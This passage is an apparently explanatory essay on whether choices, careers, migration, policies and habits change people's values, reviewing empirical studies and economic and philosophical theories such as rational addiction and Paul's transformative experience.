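Researchers then tried to remove the flaw, in one case by stopping people's existing tastes from affecting their choices. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do decisions shape preference?*, did this with "blind" choices, in which people believed they were choosing between options but could not see what they were. People still came to prefer what they thought they had chosen.

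Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and differ by *d* = 0.40, the average member of the higher group scores above about 66 per cent of the lower group. Enisman and colleagues also found no sign that journals had inflated the result by leaving failed studies unpublished. This is good evidence that choosing changes preferences, although the original method exaggerated the effect.

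One careful experiment, described in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, found no evidence that choosing changed participants' preferences. Participants compared the items directly, instead of being assumed indifferent between items they had rated equally.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used lotteries with real money in *Does choice change preferences?* Participants first chose between a target lottery and a randomly assigned alternative that was either obviously better or obviously worse. This let the experimenters control who chose the target and who rejected it, without deceiving anyone. Participants later chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

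This result is compatible with the meta-analysis. Nobody feels torn about turning down an obviously worse lottery, so dissonance theory does not predict any change. The experiment is evidence against the idea that merely choosing something makes people like it. The results may also differ because a lottery states its prizes and odds in full, whereas people given only the name of a holiday destination have to imagine much of what it offers.

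The change can apparently last for years. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked students to rate 80 holiday destinations and choose between pairs of them. When students chose between two places they had rated equally, they rated the chosen place higher both a few minutes later and about three years later. When a computer made the choices, its picks had no effect on their ratings. But only 18 of the 39 students took part in the follow-up, and nine of those had made their own choices. The average shifts were less than half a point on a six-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. Sharot and colleagues mention an older study in which people overvalued the option they had chosen less after experiencing it, but still undervalued the one they had rejected.

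These experiments may not have changed any fundamental preference. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who sees a shampoo, remembers buying it before and concludes that she must like it. She has acquired a belief about her own tastes, which may be false if she bought the shampoo in a hurry or because it was on offer. Someone choosing between two equally rated holidays may have had no settled preference between them. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli count forming a preference where there was none as a preference change, but it is a much smaller change than coming to value obedience over independence.

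### Arguing for the other side

Another classic method is to have people act against their opinions. Typically, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. Some are told to write it, while others are reminded that they may refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they cannot tell themselves that they had no choice.

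In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. The study they modelled theirs on had found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people in each group. Most participants in the replication wrote in favour of raising tuition fees, some after being reminded that they were free to refuse and others after simply being told to write. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, the first group averaged 2.60 afterwards and the second averaged 2.66. Those who were reminded of their freedom reported feeling much freer, but the reminder had no detectable effect on their opinions.

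Writing the essay did change students' attitudes, though not in the way the theory predicted. Students who wrote about an unrelated topic averaged 2.14, so arguing for the policy raised support by about half a point (*d* = 0.26). The simplest explanation is that students spent five minutes listing arguments for higher fees and found one or two of them persuasive. That would change their beliefs about what higher fees would do, but they could still care as much as before about their own money and the quality of the teaching they received.

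### Do careers change people's values?

Researchers can't assign people to a career for ten years, so they follow people who have chosen one. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police trainees, university students and migrants. They used questionnaires based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes conformity, self-direction (independence in thought and action), power and benevolence. Because some people rate everything highly, the researchers scored each value relative to that person's average rating.

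The police study is very close to Aneri's case. In the second week of their training, English recruits already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other British people of similar age. By then they had taken an oath and been fitted for uniforms, but had not worked alongside serving officers. Nine months later they had made arrests and done placements in settings such as prisons, but their average scores on these three values had not changed significantly.

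This suggests that people who value conformity join the police, but doesn't support the idea that the police make them value it. However, only 39 recruits completed both questionnaires. A sample of that size will usually detect a medium-sized change of *d* = 0.5 but could easily miss one of 0.2. Nine months is also short compared with a career. And the recruits had little need to change because their values already suited the job when they started, whereas Aneri's would not.

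The finding still matters for her decision. With the illustrative utilities used earlier, police work scores 7 if training changes her and 3 if it doesn't, while conservation work scores 6. Even if she judges each job by the values she will have while doing it, she should join the police only if the probability *p* that training changes her is above 75 per cent, because 3 + 4*p* must be greater than 6. The earlier example used 80 per cent, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that much confidence.

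Bardi and colleagues found similar results when they followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students through their three-year degrees. From the start, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. These differences did not grow, and a separate group of prospective students showed the same pattern 8 to 11 months before their courses began.

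Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their final year had come to value power more, and those considering a highly paid career had come to value benevolence less. Their plans may have changed their values, but it is just as possible that their values changed for other reasons and they revised their plans to match.

### What happens when people emigrate

Migration changes more of a person's life at once than joining the police does. A police recruit who misses making her own decisions can take up a hobby in the evenings, but a migrant has a new job, new acquaintances, a new language and new public services. Bardi and colleagues therefore expected migrants' values to change more. They analysed questionnaires from 151 Poles, who completed them within three months of arriving in Britain and again nine and eighteen months later.

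The migrants' values already differed from those of other Poles on arrival, mostly in the direction of British values. Over the next eighteen months, their overall profile moved closer to the British one, and a statistical measure of the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.26 and then to 0.16. This is the study's best evidence that a person's circumstances can change their broad values.

The changes in particular values are harder to interpret. Only two of the ten values changed clearly. The table gives the averages, and negative numbers mean people rated a value below their personal average.

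| Group | Self-direction | Power |
|---|---|---|
| People in Poland | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Migrants on arrival | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| Migrants after 18 months | 0.66 | −1.08 |
| People in Britain | 0.48 | −0.93 |

If the migrants were adopting British values, their scores for self-direction should have stopped at about 0.48, but they went past it. Their scores for power did move towards the British average, but this was also a move back towards the Polish one. Arriving in a new country with few prospects may have temporarily made power seem unimportant, in which case part of the change was a return to normal. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have valued self-direction more because they had more opportunities to pursue it.

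The analysis had no matching group of people who stayed in Poland and answered the same questions over the same period. It also left out people who went home, whose values may have changed least.

Long-running surveys of adults don't show a strong connection between events and values either. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* followed a panel of Americans for nine years, starting when they were 45 on average. Their values showed no general trend with age, and changes in their values were unrelated to the good and bad events they reported. But the correlations between earlier and later scores were only 0.13 to 0.23, where 1 would mean that people kept their relative positions exactly and 0 that earlier scores didn't predict later ones. Individuals may therefore have changed a great deal in different directions without moving the average, though inaccurate questionnaires would also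 produce low correlations.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reviews other panels, including one of Australian adults who answered twice, two years apart. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.58 for self-direction but only 0.26 for power. The values of groups of adults seem to change slowly, but it is much less certain that individuals' values do, or that people's own decisions are responsible when their values change.

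### Fines, defaults and habits

Policies offer a different kind of evidence because a government or business can introduce a rule and then withdraw it. If the rule affects people only by changing their incentives, withdrawing it should return their behaviour to what it was before.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels if they were more than ten minutes late to collect a child. Lateness eventually rose to about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept arriving late just as often.

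The fine may have made parents care less about the teachers who had to wait for them, but Gneezy and Rustichini offered two other explanations. Parents may have learned from the small fine that the centre would do nothing very serious if they were late, and they would still know this after the fine was gone. Alternatively, the fine may have turned the teachers' waiting from a favour into a service that parents could buy. Parents could then be late without feeling inconsiderate, even if they cared as much as ever about being considerate. To show that parents cared less, one would want to know whether they had become less considerate towards teachers in other ways.

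The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed a much wider range of evidence in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He argued that markets and other institutions influence what people want, as well as setting the prices they face. For example, institutions affect how people interpret a situation, which norms survive and how parents bring up their children. These effects need separate tests, because a person who bargains hard in a market and shares generously at home may have the same preferences in both places but think different behaviour is appropriate.

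Some of a policy's framing effects would probably disappear if the policy were withdrawn. Suppose that, compared with the usual kind of fridge, a new kind is equally likely to save its buyer £150 or cost an extra £100. Many people give losses about twice the weight of gains, so they value the new fridge at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25 and don't buy it. If the government bans the old kind, buyers may come to see the new fridge as normal and stop giving the possible loss extra weight. They would then value it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25. Their beliefs about fridges have not changed, so this isn't learning. If lifting the ban would restore the old valuation, it isn't a lasting change in what they care about either.

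Defaults can affect even very serious choices. Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave seriously ill patients a form asking what care they wanted near the end of life. When the box for comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose comfort care, compared with 43 per cent when the box for extending life was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the pre-ticked boxes and let them change their answers, but almost nobody did. The default may have given patients a preference they had lacked. The patients may also have taken it as advice, or have been unwilling to reopen a painful question.

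People may also change what they want by forming habits. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students to go to a gym several times in a month. Students who had not been regular visitors went more often even after the payments stopped. They may have come to enjoy exercise for its own sake, become fitter so that it hurt less, or learned how to use the machines. An economist who believes that tastes never change would explain all of this by greater skill and less discomfort, and attendance records alone cannot rule that out.

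### Growing up under another system

The division of Germany exposed similar people to very different institutions for about forty years. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used answers from a large household survey, conducted in 1997 and 2002, about whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for financial security during, for example, illness, old age and unemployment. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say the state. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and it shrank between the two surveys. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear at that rate.

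They found that some of the difference arose because the East was poorer and so had more to gain from government help. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how well a person does in life, which is a reason to want more state support even for someone with the same basic values as a West German. The survey shows lasting differences in political attitudes, some of which may rest on different beliefs about how society works.

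The two populations also differed at the start, which weakens the comparison. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the regions that became East Germany already had a larger working class and more support for the Communist Party before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East's population then left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked communism had the most reason to go. Some of the regime's apparent influence may therefore be selection, as with the police recruits.

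Most East Germans did not choose their regime. If living under it changed their values, other people's decisions helped form those values. That would not show that a person's own choice of career or country has a similar effect on their values.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of selection, but they don't always separate preferences from opportunities. The economist Robert Jensen arranged for recruiters to visit randomly selected Indian villages over three years and help young women find jobs in call centres and similar businesses. In results published in 2012, women in those villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry or have a child during that time than women elsewhere. They also said they wanted to work more over their lives. The recruiters clearly changed what these women did and planned, but may not have changed their underlying preferences. A woman who has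 always wanted both an income and a family may postpone marriage simply because a good job has become available.

### Do people see the change coming?

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people, aged 18 to 68, about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform today.

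One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a survey that measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and concluded that the error lay more in people's predictions of change than in their memories of it. That comparison covered only personality, not values or tastes.

Predicted ratings can also hide changes that people expect. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years. If researchers ask for her future rating, she will sensibly answer 5, and they will record that she expects no change, although she is certain she will change. The concert result avoids this problem, since uncertainty about her future tastes should make her pay less for a ticket. However, people asked about a current favourite know only that they might lose interest in it, whereas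 those asked about an old favourite know they already have.

It would be better to ask people for a prediction, change their circumstances and then see what happens. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy did this in another experiment on gym visits, published in 2015. They paid students to attend and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments ended. The students greatly overestimated how often they would go. The payments did leave them going more often than a comparison group, but they had not predicted this effect or foreseen that going to the gym would change how much they wanted to go.

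## Can a change of goals be redescribed as one unchanging utility function?

Some economists would say that students who keep going to the gym after the payments stop have become fitter without wanting anything new. If every apparent change of goals were like this, each person would have one utility function for life and would never have to choose between two.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defended this approach for economics in general. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They did not think anyone could prove directly that tastes are stable and shared, so they proposed to assume it, look for changes in prices and incomes behind every change in behaviour, and judge the assumption by how much it explained.

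### Music and heroin

In this theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as prestige, euphoria or the appreciation of music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds a skill, a form of what they called consumption capital. Suppose an hour of listening costs £20 in lost wages, and gives a novice 2 units of appreciation but an experienced listener 5. A unit then costs the novice £10 and the experienced listener £4. People usually consume more of something when it gets cheaper, so a listener will seek more appreciation as she gains experience, even though she values it exactly as much as before.

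Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, which makes euphoria more expensive. If a dose used to give 10 units and now gives 4, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 needs two doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though he values euphoria as much as before.

The same reasoning applies to many other cases, including advertising, which changes what people believe a product will do for them. It also explains why old people adapt more slowly than young people to a new economic system, since they have more knowledge suited to the old one and fewer years to benefit from replacing it. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) distinguishes personal capital, which comes from past experience, from social capital, which comes from other people's influence.

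An article in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker defined changes of taste out of existence by modelling them as changes in consumption capital. This is only partly fair. A trained listener can pick out themes in a fugue that a novice misses, and a researcher could test for this ability without asking how many concerts she attends. If keen concertgoers turned out to hear no more than anyone else, the explanation would be false. But if the only evidence of someone's social capital is that she now buys what her friends buy, saying that it has grown adds nothing to the observation.

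### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea into a mathematical model. At any moment a person's utility is u(y, c, S), where c is present consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that represents the lasting effects of past consumption of c. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

Present consumption adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of it wears off in each period. (The full equation has another term for anything the person spends on changing the stock directly.)

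For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers the utility of any given level of consumption, which is tolerance. It can also raise the extra utility of consuming one more unit, and past use can then increase present demand. A heavy smoker may feel worse than a non-smoker and still get more from the next cigarette.

Here is a made-up example. A smoker who buys c packs a week has a weekly utility, after paying for them, of

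(6 + 0.2S)c − c²/2 − 3S

and half of his stock wears off each week. If he considers only the current week, his best choice is always 6 + 0.2S packs. He starts with S = 0, buys 6 packs and gets a utility of 36 − 18 = 18. The next week S is 6 and he buys 7.2. The week after that S is 10.2 and he buys about 8. He eventually levels off at 10 packs, with S = 20 and a utility of 100 − 50 − 60 = −10. He would have been better off never smoking, which scores 0. But if he now went a week without cigarettes, his utility for that week would be −60. The formula has stayed the same throughout.

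Becker and Murphy's consumers look further ahead than this smoker and weigh each pack's appeal against its price and the discounted future harm it causes. A larger stock can raise both the harm and the appeal of the next pack, so past use increases present demand only if the appeal rises by more. This is more likely when people discount the future heavily and when the effects of past use wear off quickly. In the example, someone who cared about all later weeks as much as the present one would have almost no reason to smoke until near the end of his life.

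People who look ahead can still become addicted. A soldier under great stress in Vietnam might have used enough heroin to keep wanting it at home, even if he would have abstained without the war. Becker and Murphy note that most addicted veterans stopped when they came back, but many did not. Critics said that the model makes addicts happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from using the drug.

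Becker and Murphy also proposed a test. Smokers who look ahead should smoke less now if they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, whereas smokers who ignore the future will not react until the price goes up. They also cited the response to health warnings. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person fell by an estimated 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, though the worst effects on their health were decades away.

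This is good evidence that many smokers look ahead, but not that their tastes are stable. Someone who expected smoking to change his tastes would also have a reason to smoke less if he learned that the new taste would be expensive or dangerous to satisfy.

The smoker in the example can be described as having changing goals or one unchanging utility function. His ideal is 6 packs at first and 10 later, which most people would call a change in his taste for cigarettes. The single utility function also compares his conditions before and after the habit forms, through the term −3S. If that term were +3S, a smoker who thought only about the current week would buy the same number of packs, but the habit would leave him much better off, so we cannot tell from his purchases which term is right. If a smoker looked ahead, his purchases could show how he ranks the two conditions when he chooses, but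 to use the model we have to assume that he will always rank them that way.

### From ice cream to police work

Pettigrew considers a similar proposal as advice for individuals, called the Unchanging Utility Solution. Suppose a woman enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, and on Monday a friend offers to bring her a tub of ice cream on Friday. She should ask for chocolate, because she values the pleasure of eating throughout the week and only the flavour that gives her more of it changes. Pettigrew's brother jokingly ignored this when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

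It is harder to say what Aneri, who is choosing between conservation and police work, values throughout. Pettigrew thinks the most natural answer is that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. This rule scores each moment of her life by the values she holds at that moment. With the illustrative utilities used earlier, police work scores 7 by the values she would have as an officer, and conservation work scores 6 by the values she would keep, so the rule favors joining the police.

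Pettigrew objects that the rule gives too little weight to her present values. They have no effect on the value the rule assigns to a life in which she would have lost them, however different her new values would be. If a cult could teach her to value obedience above everything, and then satisfy that value at 8, the rule would require her to join.

The two cases also differ because the ice-cream eater would agree, on both Monday and Friday, that the best plan is sorbet on Monday and chocolate on Friday. Aneri already knows that she would enjoy police work after the training and still thinks it the worse life for her, but as an officer she would think it the better one. Her values are constant only if "getting what she prefers" counts as a single value, although what she prefers has changed. The rule does give her an answer, but only by providing a way to choose between two sets of goals,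 so it doesn't show that she had one set all along.

Judging lives moment by moment causes problems even when nobody's values are corrupted. Chinara, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will care very much about having written a book but won't much value the writing itself. Once the book is finished, she will no longer care about having written one. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule assigns the project no value. Pettigrew thinks it would be rational for her to write the novel, since every day she would be working towards something she values. He allows that the rule could instead add up how much she values her whole life at each moment, which would assign the novel some value. But this combines the views of different selves and is no longer a case of one unchanging goal.

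### Preferences about preferences

People's preferences about their own preferences might be another source of stability. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and doesn't value frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who gets the balance right, will change him. If his preferences about what he values decide the matter, he should see more of her.

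Consumption capital would not explain Giang's wish very well. He is already witty and could enjoy joking with his friends, but he thinks joking is a waste of time and would rather be someone who didn't think so.

His wish settles the matter as long as it doesn't change. But suppose a woman prefers to remain childless and is glad to have that preference, and that if she became a parent she would prefer parenthood and be glad of that too. Her preferences about her preferences would then have changed as well. She could ask which of these higher preferences she would prefer to have, but that might also change, and the same problem could recur at each higher level. Most people soon reach a level at which they have no preferences. Pettigrew can imagine someone who wishes he preferred Handel to *The X Factor* and also hates himself for this snobbery, but finds preferences at any higher level far-fetched.

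Pettigrew also asks why the higher preference should take priority. A person who likes spy novels and wishes he liked Virginia Woolf could remove the conflict by learning to like Woolf or by giving up the wish. The wish may not deserve priority just because it comes from reflection. Reflection can expose an inconsistency, but when someone's values are already consistent, Pettigrew doubts that it makes sense to say reflection improves them, since it is unclear whether to judge by the old values or the new ones.

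### One true set of values

A learner driver may stop wanting to practise when she hears that the examiner passes nearly everyone, though her fundamental preferences stay the same. Some philosophers think that all changes of value are like this because people's values are really opinions about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and says that Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view, the utility a person assigns to an outcome is

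U(outcome) = Σ P(V is correct) × V(outcome)

where the sum runs over every scale of value V that might be the correct one. New parents often talk in this way, as when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family.

Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She gives equal credence to two scales of value. A soldier's life is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, and civilian life is worth 5 on both. A soldier's life is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her, and she is indifferent. She expects to be 90 per cent confident in one of the scales by age 30, but can't tell which. A soldier's life will then be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her, with equal probability. The average is 5, so Effie's present view already agrees with her expected future view.

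Fernando's case is different because he can predict which way his opinion will move. He wants to leave part of his pension to charity but knows that he will favour his children when he retires. If his older self will be wiser, he should change his mind now. But someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, and this gives him no reason to believe it now. Fernando has to decide whether ageing is more like acquiring evidence or more like taking a drug. Aneri faces the same question about police training. If the training would make her value conformity whether or not conformity deserved it, her later opinion is poor evidence of conformity's worth.

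The theory also requires a single correct scale, which Pettigrew finds extremely implausible. The scale would have to specify exactly how much self-direction is worth giving up for a little more conformity, and anyone who weighed the two differently would be mistaken. A person could believe that cruelty is objectively bad without believing anything so precise about careers.

### A fixed ranking with changing reasons

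The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List accept that people's preferences change without new information, but look for something stable that explains the changes. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) builds on their model, which describes each option as a set of attributes. At any time only some attributes matter to a person, and she compares options by those alone. Her ranking of sets of attributes never changes. If *M* is the set of attributes that matter to her now, she prefers *x* to *y* when she ranks the attributes of *x* that are in *M* above the attributes of *y* that are in *M*.

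Suppose police work offers clear rules and comradeship, and conservation work offers clear rules and some discretion. Aneri now cares about rules and discretion, so she compares rules alone with rules plus discretion and chooses conservation. After police training she cares about rules and comradeship instead, so she compares rules plus comradeship with rules alone and prefers the police. Her underlying ranking, which puts rules plus either discretion or comradeship above rules alone, has not changed.

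Because the ranking is fixed, the model requires a person to make the same choices whenever the same attributes matter to her. An employer who marks candidates down for their race can decide to ignore race, but she cannot start to favour the candidates she used to reject unless another attribute, such as an affirmative action policy, begins to matter to her. Boissonnet and colleagues add that people choose which attributes should matter according to a stable preference about their own preferences, and can reconsider only the attributes they have become aware of. Two people with the same rankings can therefore end up with different preferences because they became aware of the same things in a different order.

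This account fits Aneri better than consumption capital does, because it describes what has changed in her rather than treating the change as merely a gain in skill. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that it does not cover people who form a preference where they had none. It also does not specify which attributes ought to matter to Aneri, which she needs to know before she accepts either job.

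### What evidence could tell the difference?

A single utility function can describe a change of preferences if it includes the date. For example, if a woman prefers conservation work this year and police work next year, a function that assigns conservation 6 and police work 3 this year, and 4 and 7 next year, fits her preferences. But such a function could fit any other pattern with different numbers, so it doesn't explain her preferences.

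Stigler and Becker wanted to avoid this, and thought the laws of demand would constrain their explanations. But assuming stable tastes yields few predictions until someone specifies how the stock works. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy, who also assumed stable tastes, concluded that long-run demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods. To explain binge eating, they needed a second stock, so that body weight and a habit of eating could build up and wear off at different speeds. Each addition may be reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if another stock can always be added.

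It helps to measure the stock separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the gym experiments, researchers could have tested students' fitness and asked how unpleasant they found a standard workout. If students went to the gym more often without becoming fitter or finding exercise easier, greater skill and less discomfort would not explain the increase.

Even an accurate measure of skill would not show whether someone's view of her life as a whole had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the link between blood sugar and eating as evidence that preferences really change. But that link is easy to describe with unchanging preferences, since food gives a hungry person more pleasure and she would have agreed beforehand that she should eat when hungry. Self-restraint is harder to describe this way because it involves deciding which appetites to have. Researchers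 could test for this difference among police recruits by asking them, before and after training, to rank two careers, each described in full, including how much they would enjoy it. If the ranking stayed the same, one utility function might be enough, but if the recruits reversed it without having learned anything relevant, their goals would have changed.

Choices could provide similar evidence. A smoker who follows one consistent plan expects to agree with his later decision, so he has no reason to pay just to make cigarettes unavailable to himself next month. Becker and Murphy can explain why he would pay for a stop-smoking clinic, because it may make stopping less painful. Researchers would therefore have to offer him a restriction that didn't help him in any other way.

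The test with recruits has a similar complication. Training also teaches them what police work is like, so a recruit might change her ranking because she had misjudged the job. A comparison group could spend the same months observing officers at work without joining the force. If only the recruits came to rank police work higher, it would be harder to explain the change by what they had learned about the job.

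## Is there a rational way to make a choice that will change one's goals?

Aneri faces two difficulties in choosing between conservation and police work. She can't yet know what police work is like, and it is unclear whether she should judge it by her present goals or her future ones. These difficulties often occur together, but solving one may not help solve the other.

### Opting, converting and drifting

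Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. Decision theory suits middle-sized decisions well, such as planning a week's groceries. A shopper facing identical cans of soup has no reason to prefer one of them, so she simply picks. Big personal decisions, which Ullmann-Margalit called opting, are at the other extreme.

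Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* lists four features of these decisions. The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values, and it is irreversible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows this and believes that she has a genuine choice. Finally, she remains aware of the option she rejected and may judge the life she chose against it. One example is Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved. Resigning from the police wouldn't give Aneri back her old values, and by then she might not want them.

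A convert also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled to change it rather than free to choose, and she usually comes to see her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy was a convert when he went to live among the peasants. An onlooker can't always tell conversion from calculation, because both can lead to the same act. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, for example, became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers.

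A drifter knows he is making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. He takes a temporary post, then a promotion, then a house near the office, and sees years later that he has chosen a career. Ullmann-Margalit cites a report that many lawbreakers take up crime step by step, without ever deciding to. She thought some drifters deceive themselves, since an informed observer could have told them where the first step would lead.

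Only the opter is looking for reasons, and Ullmann-Margalit doubted that an opter could find adequate ones. She called a person's beliefs and desires their "rationality base", and opting replaces one base with another. An opter expects to notice different things afterwards and interpret them differently, and she can't calculate the result in advance the way she could with ordinary new information.

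*Big Decisions* includes a story about a man who hesitated to have children because parenthood had made all his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became as boring as he had feared, and was happy. To the question of whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit responds, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The story poses a problem for her own argument, which relies heavily on the opter's ignorance of her future outlook. This man predicted his fairly well, but he still had no obvious way to decide whether his present distaste for it should outweigh his later contentment.

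Ullmann-Margalit also argued that people take their reasons from a framework of basic values, so they can have no reasons for choosing the framework itself, just as a mathematician can't prove the axioms she starts from. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, objects that people's values don't form a deductive system. People often start to doubt a basic commitment when they dislike its results, as many disillusioned communists did. This seems right, and it means a change of basic values can be rational. But the communists had lived with the results of their old values, whereas Aneri has to assess values she has never held.

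A choice may be reasonable even if nobody can show that it is the best one, and Ullmann-Margalit did not conclude that opters are mad. She suggested that people can sometimes break a big decision into smaller, reversible ones. For example, a couple can live together before marrying, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post.

But the small steps may change the person too. Suppose Aneri volunteers with the police for four short periods, and each one raises the value she places on police work by 1 and lowers the value she places on conservation by 0.5. She first prefers conservation by 6 to 3. After two periods both jobs score 5, and after four she prefers police work by 7 to 4. She may have learned nothing that justifies the reversal. She could write down beforehand what she wants to find out, such as how much discretion constables have, but her values could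 still shift as she learned this.

### Paul's two problems

In "Becoming a Vampire", the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all become vampires and love their new lives, but they can't explain to a human why.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about or how she defines herself. Tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, is usually transformative only in the epistemic sense. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both senses, and Paul thinks becoming a parent often is too.

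Her argument about ignorance has four premises, in the version given by Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*:

1. The person can't know the subjective value of at least one outcome, that is, the value of what it would be like to experience it.
2. Subjective value plays the central role in her decision.
3. If both of these are true, she can't rank her options.
4. A decision can't be rational unless the person can rank her options.

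If the premises are true, transformative decisions are neither rational nor irrational. The argument doesn't apply to someone who has a child only because she needs an heir, since she isn't basing her choice on what parenthood is like. Pettigrew has pointed out that it also doesn't apply to constructivist decision theory, which requires only coherent preferences.

Paul objects that the agent lacks one of the utilities that the expected utility formula requires. A diner who has never eaten durian can't assign a utility to its taste, even if she knows the probability that the kitchen has some. The natural reply is that she can average other people's ratings, much as Effie averaged two scales of value, and compare the result with her own rating of pineapple.

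Relying on other people's ratings of an experience works only if the person choosing is typical of those who supplied them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is a half. This is a good reason to be careful with averages, but patients face the same difficulty with a drug's side effects, and people don't usually conclude that those patients can't choose rationally.

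Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa have a simpler counterexample. Everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. A person can rationally decide to look, so she can know that an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like. Paul answers that this person isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and that an authentic choice has to rest on values she assigns for herself. This is a large concession, because if a prospective parent can learn from testimony roughly how good parenthood would be for her, she can choose rationally, and the remaining worry is whether the choice is fully her own.

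Paul raises the other problem in a talk for the website Edge, using the example of a woman who doesn't want children and thinks of herself as essentially child-free. All the research and all her friends indicate that if she became a parent, she would think it by far the best way to live. To maximise her future utility, she should replace her present self with one she doesn't want to be. Paul thinks rationality may then require a kind of self-alienation.

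More information about parenthood won't help this woman, because Paul has already supposed that she has all the evidence. Better evidence can even make her problem worse, because the more confident she is that parents love being parents, the more sharply their verdict conflicts with hers. Like Fernando with his pension, she has to decide whether the later opinion is the wiser one. The vampires' testimony raises the same doubt, since they now have the preferences of vampires. Decision theorists can at least reduce uncertainty about how an outcome will feel. They have much less to offer on whose values to judge it by, which is the problem that Aneri and the man who feared becoming boring have.

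### Choosing in order to find out

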